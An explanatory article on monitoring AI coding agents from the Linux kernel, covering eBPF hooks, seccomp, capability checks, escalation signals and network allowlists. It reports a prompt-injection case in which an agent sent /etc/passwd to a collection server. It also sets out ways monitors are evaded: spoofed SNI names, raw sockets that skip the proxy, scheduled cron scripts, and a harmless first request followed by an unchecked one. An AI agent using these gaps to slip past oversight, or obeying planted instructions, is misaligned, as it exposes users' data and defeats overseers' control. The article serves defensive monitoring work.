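# Monitoring AI Agents from the Linux Kernel: eBPF, Seccomp Notifications and Capability Violations

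## How an agent's actions reach the Linux kernel and where they can be observed

An AI agent is software that lets a language model act on a computer. The model produces text, and the software around it carries out the actions named in that text, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. On a Linux machine, any action that touches a file, starts a program or opens a network connection passes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, the network hardware and the memory that programs use. Kernel-level monitoring attaches small programs or filters where these actions pass through the kernel. They give whoever oversees the agent a record of what happened on the machine that doesn't rely on the agent's own account, and some can stop an action before it takes effect.

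Administrators used these techniques on servers before language-model agents became common, with open-source tools such as Falco and Tetragon. Agents are harder to monitor because they choose which programs to run as they work, while server software tends to start a predictable set. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that watches only the version-control program git and fails when the agent gets a similar result with curl and bash.

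### Programs, processes and containers

The processor runs kernel code in a privileged mode and all other programs, which make up user space, in a restricted one. A user-space program can compute freely in its own memory, but to open a file it has to make a system call. It puts the call's number and arguments in the processor's registers and transfers control to the kernel, which checks the request, carries it out and returns a result or an error code. The call `openat` opens a file, `execve` starts a program and `connect` opens a connection to a network address.

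A process is a running program with its own memory and its own number, the PID. An existing process creates a new one by copying itself with `fork` (or the related call `clone`), and the copy then usually calls `execve` to replace itself with another program. Because each process has a parent, a monitor that records these calls can reconstruct the whole process tree below an agent.

When a process opens a file or a network connection, the kernel adds an entry to the process's descriptor table and returns the entry's number, called a file descriptor. Later reads and writes identify the file or connection only by this number. To interpret a write to descriptor 5, a monitor therefore needs to have already recorded what descriptor 5 refers to. It can record this, for example, by hooking the kernel function `fd_install`, which runs each time a process gains a descriptor, according to Tetragon's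 *Hook points*.

Agents often run in containers. A container is a set of ordinary processes that a container manager has placed in their own namespaces and cgroups. A namespace gives those processes a separate view of system resources such as process numbers, mounted file systems or network interfaces. A cgroup (control group) lets the kernel apply a limit or rule to a group of processes together. Containers on one machine share one kernel. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, treats this mainly as a danger, since hundreds of mutually distrustful workloads may depend on the same kernel to keep them apart. The shared kernel also makes monitoring easier, because one monitor on the host covers every container there. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so monitoring an agent inside one requires a monitor inside the virtual machine.

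### One tool call from text to system calls

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to install the dependencies of a Python project and run the tests. Zheng and colleagues describe most such agents as consisting of a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes prompts and results between them. The framework and the loop together form the harness, which sends the request to the model, usually over an encrypted connection to a provider's servers. The harness receives text that names the shell as the tool and `pip install -r requirements.txt && pytest` as the command. So far the kernel has handled little more than encrypted bytes sent and received through a network socket.

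The harness now forks, and the child calls `execve` to become a shell. The shell splits the line at the `&&` and forks a child, which becomes pip, the Python package installer. Pip opens `requirements.txt`, looks up the address of the package index, connects to it and downloads archives. It may write several hundred files into a library directory. If a package includes C code, pip starts a compiler, which starts an assembler and a linker. A package may also include a build script, which can run arbitrary code. If pip succeeds, the shell forks again and starts pytest. The tests may launch a local server, connect to a database, or write temporary files and delete them a moment later.

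When the command finishes, the harness adds its printed output and exit status to the model's conversation. A typical log entry records both, along with the tool name, the command line and the time taken. The compiler, the build script, the addresses that pip contacted and the files that the tests deleted appear in the log only if one of the programs printed something about them.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, attribute this gap to how application tracing works. A platform such as Langfuse, which records model calls and tool calls, receives only the events that the application has been instrumented to report. It therefore receives nothing from a script that the agent generates on the spot, a compiled program or an uninstrumented child process. Cui, Gu and colleagues are most concerned about two cases: a script that finishes within milliseconds, before the application-level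 monitor next checks, and a child process that outlives the process that launched it, so that the application can no longer link the two. In a controlled test where one process influenced another through a file, their kernel monitor reconstructed a chain that was missing from the application's trace. Because they designed the scenario to contain such a chain, the test shows that the gap exists but not how often it affects ordinary agent work.

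The kernel's record also has gaps. It omits work done entirely in memory, such as sorting a list or comparing two plans, because that work makes no system calls. It also doesn't contain the user's request. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page and plants a backdoor in the code it is refactoring. An application log might show a successful "execute script" call, and a system monitor might show a bash process writing to a file, but neither record shows that the agent has deviated from its task. Zheng and colleagues call the disconnect between the two records a semantic gap, and it comes up in nearly every argument about kernel monitoring.

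### The life of an eBPF program

Most recent monitors collect events with eBPF, a Linux facility for small programs that the kernel checks before running and then runs inside itself when chosen events occur. Before eBPF, adding behaviour to the kernel meant either persuading its developers to change the source code or writing a kernel module, which could corrupt the running system or break with a new kernel release.

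An eBPF program is usually a short piece of C that a compiler turns into bytecode, instructions for an abstract machine. A user-space program called the loader then passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. According to eBPF Docs' *eBPF on Linux*, kernels since version 5.8 require the loader to have CAP_BPF, one of the capabilities into which Linux divides the administrator's power, plus CAP_PERFMON for programs that trace and CAP_NET_ADMIN for programs that handle network traffic. Some systems also let unprivileged processes load a restricted class of programs. An agent running under an ordinary account on a normally configured machine therefore cannot load a tracing program, so someone with more privileges must load the monitor.

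Before the kernel accepts the program, a component called the verifier examines it. Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first checks the program's control flow and rejects programs with flaws such as unreachable instructions. Then it simulates the possible paths from the first instruction, tracking the type and possible range of each register's value. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test succeeds, and can later use that range to check whether a memory access stays within bounds. The verifier also rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it, or one with a loop that it cannot show to end.

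The verifier's checks make it reasonable to run eBPF programs in the kernel of a production machine, but they do not test whether a monitor watches the right things. *eBPF Documentation*, the introduction on the eBPF project's site, states that the verifier "is not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing". A monitor with a badly written rule can therefore pass. The verifier's limits on loops and program size also restrict what a monitor can compute. Galletta designed the policy language of his system, BPFence, around these limits and gave up some expressiveness so that the compiled policies would pass.

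After verification, the kernel translates the bytecode into native instructions, and the loader attaches the eBPF program to a hook, a point in the execution of the kernel or another program where the eBPF program will run. The kernel keeps the eBPF program only as long as something refers to it, which can be a descriptor held by the loader or a "pin", a special file that represents the program. Whoever deploys a monitor must ensure that one of these references survives a loader crash.

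Each run of an eBPF program is brief, so the program keeps data it needs across runs in maps, which are data structures in kernel memory that both eBPF programs and user-space programs can read and write. A map could hold, for example, the process IDs of all the agent's descendants, with a new entry added at each fork. Zheng and colleagues filter by process tree inside the kernel, so that only events from the agent and its descendants leave it. On a busy machine, this removes most of the irrelevant events before anyone has to store them.

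eBPF programs write events to a ring buffer, a fixed-size area of memory that the user-space part of the monitor reads. An older design gave each processor its own buffer, so a fork on one processor could appear out of order with the `execve` that followed on another. All processors share the ring buffer, which preserves the order of events. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* explains that when the buffer is full, an attempt to reserve space fails immediately instead of waiting. The event is then missing from the record unless the monitor handles the failure in some other way. This is likely to happen during a burst of activity such as a large compilation, so a monitor meant to provide a complete record should at least count its failed reservations. A full buffer does not stop an eBPF program from refusing an operation, because the program does so through its return value,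 which does not pass through the buffer.

### Which hooks can refuse

The table sets out the four kinds of hook that matter most here, with examples from the test run above.

| Hook | Where it attaches | What it can record in the example | Can it refuse the operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Fixed points that kernel developers placed in the source code | Each new process and each program start | No |
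| Kprobe | Almost any instruction in the kernel; a return probe fires when a function returns | Pip's requests to open files and connect to addresses; with a return probe, whether they succeeded | Usually not; some functions allow an override |
| Uprobe | A function in a user-space program or library | The model's reply in plain text, after the encryption library has decoded it | No |
| LSM hook | Checkpoints of the Linux Security Modules framework, before a sensitive operation | The file, program or socket that a process is about to use | Yes |

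AgentSight only records activity, using three kinds of hook. A uprobe on the encryption library's read and write functions captures what the harness and the model send each other, a tracepoint reports new programs, and kprobes record calls such as `openat2` and `connect`.

The kernel consults an LSM hook before it carries out an operation. The access-control systems SELinux and AppArmor use the same hooks. When a process asks for a network socket, the kernel reaches the hook `socket_create`. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, an eBPF program attached there can return 0 to allow the socket or an error value to block it. The program can also allow the socket and only record the request. An administrator can attach the program to a single cgroup, and so to one agent's container, but then 0 denies and 1 allows. A rule moved unchanged from the whole machine to one container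 would therefore block what it used to allow.

Galletta builds his policy language on this difference. He calls an event controllable if the kernel can deny it before it takes effect and observable if a monitor can only report it. His compiler rejects any policy that tries to deny an event bound to a tracepoint. He says only LSM hooks make an event controllable, which is slightly too strict. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes overriding a function's return value, so that the function never runs and the caller receives an error. This works for system calls and security checks, but generally not for other kernel functions. Tetragon can also kill the process with a signal. Haesbaert, who works with eBPF on the security vendor Elastic's container product, prefers a refusal through an LSM hook, which gives the program an ordinary "not permitted" error. He treats the kill signal as a fallback for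 older kernels and for processors where LSM support is missing. After an error, the installer can report what went wrong and the agent can try something else or ask, whereas a killed process may leave a half-finished installation and no explanation.

The hooks also differ in how long they keep working. Tracepoints are more standardized and carry over more easily between kernel versions. Kprobes can "trap at almost any kernel code address", as Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu write in *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, but this means that a kprobe depends on a function inside the kernel that developers are free to rename or remove.

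A hook's timing affects what it records as well as whether it can refuse an operation. A hook that runs before an operation records attempts, including those that then fail. Cui and colleagues wanted a graph of real influence between processes and files, so they used hooks that run when a call returns and updated the graph only when a read or write had moved at least one byte. This prevents failed operations from creating false links, but it also omits failed attempts. An overseer may care about a failed attempt to read a password file more than anything else in the trace, because it shows what the process tried to do.

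Seccomp is a separate, older mechanism that filters the system calls a process may make. Its filters use the original, simpler form of BPF. They receive the system call's number and argument values but cannot follow pointers into memory. `openat` takes its file name by pointer and `connect` takes its network address the same way, so a filter can forbid all calls to `connect` but cannot allow one address and block another. The restriction is deliberate, because a program could otherwise change the memory between the check and the call, which is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use race. For each call the filter returns an action, such as allow, log, fail with an error or kill the process. If several filters return different actions, the strictest applies. Child processes inherit the filters, so a filter that the harness installs before it starts the shell also covers pip, the compiler and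 the tests. Another action, seccomp user notification, suspends the call and passes the decision to another process. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and presents it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

### Where the decision should fall

The people who build these systems agree on most of the mechanics but disagree about what to do when an agent's process reaches a hook. Zheng and colleagues let the action proceed, record it, and give the trace to a second language model that judges whether the action fits the agent's task. Cui and colleagues record only which processes and files have influenced one another, without assessing the agent's intent. In both systems, the judgement can draw on a long stretch of behaviour but comes after the action has taken effect.

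Designs based on seccomp user notification hold the system call, and the agent waits while a supervisor decides what to do. The supervisor can be a program with much more context than a kernel filter has, or it can bring in a person. Galletta objects to user-space monitors in general because they require a switch between kernel and user space on every relevant event and are open to check-to-use races. He wants the rule to run inside the kernel, on the same path as the operation. His example is a process that reads an SSH key, connects to another machine's remote-login port and then starts a program. Many services do each of these things, and only the sequence is suspicious, so BPFence remembers the first two steps and blocks the third. But someone has to anticipate the sequence. It is unclear who should do that for an agent whose tasks change from hour to hour, and advocates of kernel rules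 disagree about whether agents may write the rules themselves or whether only a human should be able to lift some limits.

Others doubt that monitoring should rely so heavily on the kernel. A kernel rule can block a connection to an unapproved address, but kernel events provide little evidence that an agent is sending the wrong file to an approved one. For that case they would rely on other layers, such as narrower credentials, stronger isolation, or checks on the model's text and tool calls before anything runs. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well kernel events alone can separate harmful actions from ordinary work. If they separate them poorly, a kernel rule will either block the test run or let the attack through, and a supervisor who has to decide on every suspended call will soon approve them without looking.

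## Privilege checks, escalation attempts and undeclared connections as signals

Most kernel events mean little until someone knows what the agent was asked to do, but privilege checks and network connections come with a rule to compare them against. When a process attempts something that requires administrator privileges, the kernel checks whether it has them, and a monitor can record the result. When a process opens a network connection, a monitor can compare the destination with a list approved beforehand. However, ordinary development work triggers privilege checks all the time, and the kernel handles destinations as numeric addresses, while the approved list usually contains names.

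### Linux capabilities and the kernel's check

Traditionally, a Unix process running as root (effective user ID 0) bypassed all permission checks, while every other process was subject to them. The Linux man page *capabilities(7)* explains that Linux 2.2 divided root's power into separate units called capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold one at a time. For example, CAP_CHOWN lets a process change the owner of any file, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets it ignore file permissions, and CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE lets it listen on network ports below 1024. CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets it read and alter the memory of other processes, and CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load code into the kernel.

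Capabilities differ greatly in how much they permit. CAP_SYS_PACCT covers a single system call, while CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting file systems, creating most kinds of namespace and several dozen other operations. Linux man-pages suggest calling it "the new root" because it covers so much. *KubeCap* (2026), a paper on trimming capabilities in the container-management system Kubernetes, links CAP_SYS_ADMIN to a kernel flaw that can turn one compromised container into a compromised cluster. A monitor should therefore report which capability a process asked for, since a count of failed checks would hide this difference.

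Each thread of a process holds five sets of capabilities. The kernel consults only the *effective* set when it checks permission. The *permitted* set contains what the thread may move into its effective set. The *inheritable* and *ambient* sets affect what survives when the thread starts another program with `execve`, and the *bounding* set limits what a program file can add. At each `execve` the kernel computes the new permitted set as

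(inheritable & file's inheritable) | (file's permitted & bounding) | ambient

where & keeps what two sets share and | merges them. An ordinary program file has no capabilities attached and an ordinary account's ambient set is usually empty, so every term is empty and the agent's shell starts with no capabilities. The result is different for a set-user-ID program, a file marked to run with its owner's identity instead of the caller's. If root owns the file, as with sudo, the kernel normally treats it as if it carried every capability, and the new process receives everything in the bounding and inheritable sets. Whoever launches the agent can limit this beforehand by emptying both.

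A short kernel function, `cap_capable`, performs the check. It accounts for user namespaces, which give a group of processes their own user IDs and capabilities. The function starts from the user namespace that owns the resource. If the process belongs to that namespace, the check passes only if the process's effective set contains the capability. If the resource belongs to a namespace nested below the process's own, the function works upwards through the parents until it can decide. A user who created a namespace directly below their own has every capability over it. If the resource's namespace is neither the process's own nor nested below it, the check fails, so a process can hold every capability inside a private namespace and still fail a check on the host's devices.

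Rome (2024), in *[v9] security*, added a tracepoint that fires after the function computes its result. The record contains the process's credentials, the namespace that owns the resource, the namespace in which the process held the capability (blank if the check failed), the capability's number and the result. An eBPF program attached there can add the process ID, command name and cgroup. The record doesn't identify the file or device, so a monitor has to join it to other events from the same thread.

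The older tool `capable`, introduced in *Linux bcc Tracing Security Capabilities* (Gregg, 2016), printed the time, user, process, command and capability for each privilege check, but not whether the check succeeded. That was enough for its original purpose of finding out which capabilities an application used.

Gregg also found that some failed checks are harmless. A small utility called `lsb_release`, running under an ordinary account, triggered a series of checks for CAP_SYS_ADMIN. A stack trace showed that the kernel was allocating memory for the program and checking whether it could use a reserve kept for root. The kernel marks such checks as not worth auditing, and `capable` hid them by default, but Rome's tracepoint does not record that mark. A monitor that reported every failed CAP_SYS_ADMIN check from the tracepoint could raise an alarm for nearly every program that an unprivileged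 agent starts.

The word "capability" has other meanings in writing about agents. In capability-based security, it means an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it, much like an open file descriptor. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the heading "access control and capability models" for a broad group of agent permission systems, including one that applies Android-style permissions to tool servers. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) lists 29 "capabilities" that an agent add-on may have, such as making HTTP requests or reading credentials. In AI research generally, the word means what a model can do. None of these meanings corresponds to a check in `cap_capable`. An agent can read its user's SSH key and send it to a stranger without any Linux capability, because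 the key belongs to the account the agent runs under.

### Signs of attempted escalation

Privilege escalation occurs when a process gains privileges it did not start with. A failed privilege check shows an attempt, but a successful escalation may not cause any check to fail, so monitors also watch for changes in the privileges a process holds.

A process's credentials include its user IDs, group IDs and capability sets. Tetragon's *Monitor Process Credentials changes at the System Call layer* describes an example policy that hooks the eight system calls of the `setuid` family, which change user and group IDs. Tetragon's *Linux process credentials* generally recommends hooking internal kernel functions instead. One advantage is that these hooks can also catch the credential changes that occur when a process runs a set-user-ID program, which happen without any of those eight calls. The direction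 of a change also matters, because a service that starts as root and switches to an ordinary account is giving up privileges.

A thread cannot add capabilities to its permitted set by itself. The set grows when the thread runs a privileged program or enters a new user namespace. If a monitor records growth without either event, the monitor has missed something or someone has altered kernel memory, probably through an exploit.

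Starting a set-user-ID program is a separate event. Tetragon has a type for it, which pkg.go.dev describes as a privilege elevation because the effective user ID becomes 0. For a coding agent, the usual cause is sudo. If the account can use sudo without a password, the agent can become root with one command, without failing a check.

Attempts to load kernel code are rarer and more serious. Loading a kernel module requires CAP_SYS_MODULE, loading a replacement kernel requires CAP_SYS_BOOT, and loading a tracing eBPF program requires the capabilities described in the previous section. An agent that develops device drivers might do these things legitimately, but one that fixes a web application has no reason to.

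### The no_new_privs flag

Any Linux process can stop `execve` from granting it extra privileges by setting a flag called `no_new_privs` on itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, child processes inherit the flag, it survives `execve`, and no process can clear it. Once it is set, set-user-ID files no longer change the user ID, and capabilities attached to files no longer add to the permitted set. If the harness sets the flag before it starts the shell, sudo still starts but runs as the agent's own user and exits with an error. An unprivileged process must set the flag before it can install a seccomp filter, so a non-root harness that confines its agent with seccomp has already set it.

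The flag also makes the record easier to read, because an attempt to use sudo now appears as a set-user-ID program starting without a change of user ID. But the flag restricts only what `execve` can grant. An agent that starts as root stays root, and a suitably privileged process can still call `setuid`. Processes can also still receive open file descriptors from other processes, including descriptors for files they could not have opened themselves. According to the Linux kernel documentation, combining the flag with SELinux or a similar security module may keep the module from tightening its restrictions when a new program starts. The agent also can't use sudo to install system packages, so someone has to install any it needs in advance.

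### Ordinary work that looks like escalation

Since Linux 3.8, creating a user namespace has required no capability. A process that creates or joins one gains a full set of capabilities inside it, according to *user_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages. Browser sandboxes and container tools that run without root routinely use this feature. A monitor that looks only at user IDs and capability sets will report such a process as root with every capability, although it has gained no power over the host.

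*ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks, relies on this difference. In its kernel tasks, the secret that the agent must obtain is on a disk device, which a process can't open if it has user ID 0 only inside a user namespace. The agent has to actually escalate its privileges to read it. The benchmark can also switch the creation of user namespaces on or off, because allowing it exposes more of the kernel to attack. A new namespace is therefore worth recording, but it isn't an escalation. The namespace fields in Rome's tracepoint help separate the two by showing whether later checks concern the private namespace or the host's.

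Package installation triggers more capability checks. An installer running as root changes the owners and permissions of files, switches to less privileged accounts and runs the package's scripts. In Gregg's sample output, a few `chmod`, `chown` and `setuidgid` commands run by root cause several capability checks within a second. Many of the same steps fail under an ordinary account, and a failed attempt to write to a system directory ends in a failed capability check.

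One response is to run a program, record which capabilities it uses and allow only those, which ManKier's *bcc-capable* lists as a use of the tool. This suits a database server, which does much the same thing every day, but a recorded agent session covers only the commands the agent happened to run. Normal behavior also changes within a session. Wang and Zheng (2026), whose *Sandlock* is a sandbox for code that agents run, give the example of `npm install`, which needs network access and write access to a library directory, followed by tests that should have neither. A profile therefore works better if it can change when the test runner starts, which a monitor can observe as an `execve`.

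The published evidence on rules of this kind is thin. Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF-PATROL*, built a monitor for containers and virtual machines that compares system calls and their arguments with written rules. One rule blocks opening the password file `/etc/shadow`, and another stops users from inspecting other users' processes. They tested the monitor against several attacks, including a container escape and an escalation through `ptrace`, the call that debuggers use, and report that it detected and blocked all of them. The only false alarm came from a harmless diagnostic script that also used `ptrace`, and they eliminated the alarm by adjusting the rule. The monitor reduced throughput by at most 2.5 percent.

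These results provide little evidence about coding agents. The ordinary workloads were mainly servers such as Redis and NGINX, and Ghimire and colleagues attribute the absence of other false alarms to rules written so that they matched nothing benign in the test. One of their rules against remote shells blocks bash and Python outright, which would stop a coding agent at its first command. It is also unclear how the blocking works. They describe it as inline, but they also write that a user-space program evaluates the rules asynchronously so that the kernel doesn't have to wait. In that case, the call may finish before the program decides whether to block it.

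### Comparing declared and observed connections

An ordinary outbound connection needs no Linux capability, so the monitor has to check it against a declared list of destinations. The list usually contains host names and ports, such as pypi.org on port 443. When a process calls `connect`, the kernel receives a numeric address, so the monitor has to work out whether that address belongs to a host on the list.

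Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up each approved hostname once, when the sandbox starts, and afterwards allows only the addresses it found. This prevents DNS rebinding, in which an attacker redirects the agent by changing a name's address between the check and the connection. It also rules out wildcards, since every entry must correspond to a concrete address. If a legitimate service moves to a new address during a long session, the agent's next connection to it will look undeclared.

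A monitor can instead read the name from the first bytes the client sends. Plain HTTP requests include it, and an encrypted connection usually starts with a message that contains the name, unencrypted, in a field called SNI (server name indication). *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system for Kubernetes that diverts each new TCP connection from an agent's containers and checks it with a separate verifier. Its rules can match the name, the address or both. Since the client fills in the SNI field, a hostile program can send an approved name to an unapproved address, and a rule that matches only the name will allow the connection.

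Matching only the address can allow too much, because large hosting and content-delivery companies serve many customers from the same addresses. An agent that may reach one approved service can also reach any others at that address. Wang and Zheng therefore call address lists necessary but insufficient, and add rules for the HTTP method, host and path. For encrypted traffic, these rules work only if the sandboxed programs trust a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt the connection. Otherwise, Sandlock checks only the address and port.

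DNS lookups need their own rule, because a query can carry data to an attacker's server. Gopalakrishna's prototype allows UDP, the protocol that carries most lookups, only to the cluster's own resolver. Data hidden in queries to that resolver can still get out. The prototype's hooks also cover only IPv4, so a complete monitor would need matching ones for IPv6.

If all traffic goes through a proxy, every `connect` call shows the proxy's address, and the real destinations are in the proxy's log. A kernel rule can then treat any direct connection to another address as a violation. This catches programs that ignore the proxy setting, which is only an environment variable. In Gopalakrishna's cluster test, a raw socket bypassed a proxy used for comparison but not the kernel hook.

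A monitor that watches only `connect` misses later use of the same connection. A child process can inherit an open socket from its parent, and many programs keep a connection open for several requests. The monitor also sees no event for connections opened before it started. Gopalakrishna first built a content check that examined only the first encrypted record on a connection, then showed that after a harmless first request, a second could send data out unchecked. The revised version reads each write in plain text from the program's encryption library before it lets the data leave. Gopalakrishna recommends this check only for an honest agent that has received hostile instructions, since hostile code can use its own encryption, which the check can't read.

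Matching names and addresses also cannot catch misuse of an approved host, such as pushing source code to a stranger's account on a code-hosting site. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates kernel monitoring as the hardest kind to bypass and good at enforcing outright prohibitions, but weak when the decision depends on context. Vendors cannot claim to meet the specification with kernel monitoring alone.

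When a connection looks wrong, a reviewer needs to know what opened it. Gopalakrishna records the process, its cgroup and container identity, the original destination and a cryptographic hash of the program file, which stays the same if the file is renamed. For a Python script, though, the hash identifies the Python interpreter, so the reviewer still needs the command line and the process tree.

### A session judged event by event

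An event proves that someone broke a rule only if the rule is explicit and the event alone is enough to tell whether it applies. Galletta claims this property for BPFence, saying that its monitors raise no false alarms and miss no violations relative to the written policy. The claim assumes that the monitors are in place before the process starts and that the attacker does not try to evade known policies, for example by spreading the steps over several processes. Because the claim concerns only the policy, a correct alarm can still flag a harmless action. Other events, such as an unusually large upload, are only grounds for suspicion.

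Suppose a coding agent has to repair a failing test in a Python project. Its profile is as follows:

- It runs under an ordinary account with all five capability sets empty and `no_new_privs` set.
- It may not run set-user-ID programs or load kernel code. The profile doesn't mention user namespaces.
- It may connect to the Python package index during installation and to the company's git server at any time. Tests may connect only to the same machine.

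| Event | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| During installation, pip connects to an address found for the package index, on port 443 | Permitted | Address, port and phase all match the profile |
| A CAP_SYS_ADMIN check fails as Python starts | Permitted | The stack trace shows a routine memory check, and Python starts normally |
| `make install` tries to write to `/usr/local/lib`, and a CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE check fails | Violation | The write needs a capability outside the profile, though a default path probably explains it |
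| The agent runs sudo, and the user ID stays the same | Violation | The profile forbids set-user-ID programs; the flag prevented any escalation |
| A browser used in the tests creates a user namespace | Suspicious | Browser sandboxes do this, and the profile has no rule about it |
| A build script tries to load a kernel module, and a CAP_SYS_MODULE check fails | Violation | The profile forbids it, and nothing in the task needs it |
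| A library loaded by the tests connects to an unlisted public address | Violation | The destination is undeclared, even if the library only sends usage statistics |
| The agent sends 40 MB to the git server, where its pushes are usually a few kilobytes | Suspicious | The host is approved, and the kernel event does not show what the agent sent or to which repository |

The failed write and the attempt to load a module are both violations. Logging is enough for the failed write, and the agent will probably choose another directory. The attempt to load a module justifies stopping the session, because the script either came from a compromised package or is doing something nobody asked for.

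Several judgements would change with the profile. If the user had allowed sudo for installing system packages, the flag would have to be removed, and the monitor would then have to evaluate everything the installer did as root. A rule against user namespaces would make the browser's event a violation and might also break the tests. The usage statistics are easier to handle because someone can either allow the address or turn the feature off.

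The large push may be the most harmful event in the table, and a list of hosts can't show whether it is. A size limit would catch it, but would also catch legitimate pushes of large data files. A reviewer would learn more from what the agent read just before the push, and a limit on sending data after reading a secret uses that information. Otherwise, someone has to check whether the push fits the task.

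## The case for recording everything and interpreting it afterwards

A reviewer can't judge whether a 40 MB push fits the task without knowing what the user asked for and what the agent's processes did beforehand. The push event contains neither. Some developers conclude that a monitor should record both continuously, let the agent work, and leave the judgement until someone can review the whole session.

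Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight on this view. They observe that an instruction such as "find and fix the bug in the authentication module" does not determine what the agent will do on the machine. It may read forty files, compile something and run the tests, or it may write a script that nobody expected. Someone reading the record afterwards can see what the agent did, but anyone who writes rules beforehand has to guess, and a wrong guess either blocks legitimate work or leaves a gap.

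On this view, recording should happen at stable boundaries. Monitoring code inside an agent framework has access to prompts and tool choices, but its developers have to update it whenever the framework changes, and the agent can bypass it with a single shell command. The kernel's system-call interface changes far more slowly. Zheng and colleagues add the network connection to the model's provider as a second stable boundary, since an agent that uses a hosted model can't work without it. They call recording at these two places boundary tracing. It needs no cooperation from the agent, so it also suits closed-source agents whose code the overseer can't change.

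The semantic gap is the reason for recording at both the kernel and application levels. The AARM specification uses the gap to argue that kernel monitoring cannot suffice, whereas Zheng and colleagues treat it as a reason to join the kernel's record to the model's text. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for joining them, finding that combining kernel and application evidence generally worked better than using either alone.

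### From the model's reply to a verdict

AgentSight's uprobes on the encryption library capture prompts and replies in plain text, and its kernel probes capture events from the agent's process tree. Providers usually stream a reply in many small pieces, which a user-space program reassembles. The same program adds context to the kernel events, for example by replacing a file descriptor with the file's full path.

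The next step links the two streams. Suppose the model's reply tells the harness to run `pytest tests/test_login.py`. AgentSight looks for three signs that a later event belongs to that reply:

- Lineage: the process that opens the test file descends from the agent.
- Time: the event falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- Arguments: the file name in the reply also appears in the system call.

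Finally, AgentSight writes the linked events into a structured log and sends it to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model returns a plain-language explanation and a confidence score. The analysis runs asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for the result. Zheng and colleagues favor using a second model because it can flag attacks that match no predefined pattern.

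AgentSight's main test was a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A coding agent was asked to download and build a C project. The project's README file directed it to a web page with hidden instructions, presented as a build step, to read `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts, and send it to a collection server. The agent did so. AgentSight recorded 521 events between the page fetch and the transmission and merged them into 37. A second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated goal.

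Ordinary programs read `/etc/passwd` all the time to look up user names, and a build often contacts servers, so a rule against either event would raise constant false alarms. The sequence of events, together with the fact that the user had asked only for a build, reveals the attack.

Two other cases concerned faults. In one, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, AgentSight followed six coding agents working on one repository and showed that some of them were waiting for each other's locked files. A team that keeps the record for security can therefore also use it to find wasted time and money. However, the session with six agents still left 3,153 events to interpret after merging, compared with 37 in the attack.

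### How much the AgentSight tests establish

Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured AgentSight again and compared it with their own monitor. They used three similar tasks, with five runs each, and a newer version of the same coding agent. The table gives the increase in completion time.

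| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Both AgentSight averages come to 2.9% partly by luck, since the two measurements differ by a factor of about two for writing code and about four for compiling. The code-writing task in the original test took about 22.5 seconds, and a slightly slower reply from the model could also explain the 1.1 seconds of overhead. In the repeat, compiling finished 0.1% faster with a stripped-down AgentLoupe than with no monitor. An overhead of a few percent seems well supported, but the decimals aren't reliable. The figures also leave out the second model, and Zheng and colleagues don't report its cost or delay.

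The evidence on detection is much thinner, consisting of one attack that the researchers designed themselves and two faults. They report no score for a harmless session, so readers can't estimate how often the second model would raise a false alarm, which matters because that model is instructed to look for attacks. One caught attack is also too few to estimate how many others would get through. The trace may also include text that an attacker wrote for the second model to read.

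The links between the two streams are uncertain too. Zheng and colleagues claim that the three signals together let AgentSight "definitively establish causal relationships", but they also call the linking heuristic, and they give no rule for cases where the signals disagree. Such cases should be common. A development server that the agent started ten minutes ago is still in the process tree, so anything it does in the half second after a new reply will appear to follow from that reply. A package installation may run for several minutes, so most of its events fall outside the window and only lineage connects them to the command. Argument matching can help in both cases, but a common file name such as `config.json` can match by coincidence, and a script can build a file name that never appeared in the model's text.

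Filtering by lineage can also miss actions that an agent schedules for later. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that, following an attacker's request, writes a script and an entry for cron, the Linux service that runs programs at set times. An hour later, cron starts the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. By then the agent may have long since exited, and only the files it wrote link it to the connection. Cron is not the agent's descendant, so AgentSight's filter never passes on the events, and even if it did, an hour is far outside the window.

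### Following influence through files

Agent-Warden, the monitor that Cui and colleagues built, keeps track of such connections by label propagation. It marks the agent's process at the start and passes the mark to whatever that process influences, according to four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of its parent, and a process keeps its mark when it calls `execve` to run a different program.
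- A marked process that writes to a regular file marks the file.
- An unmarked process that reads from a marked file receives the mark.
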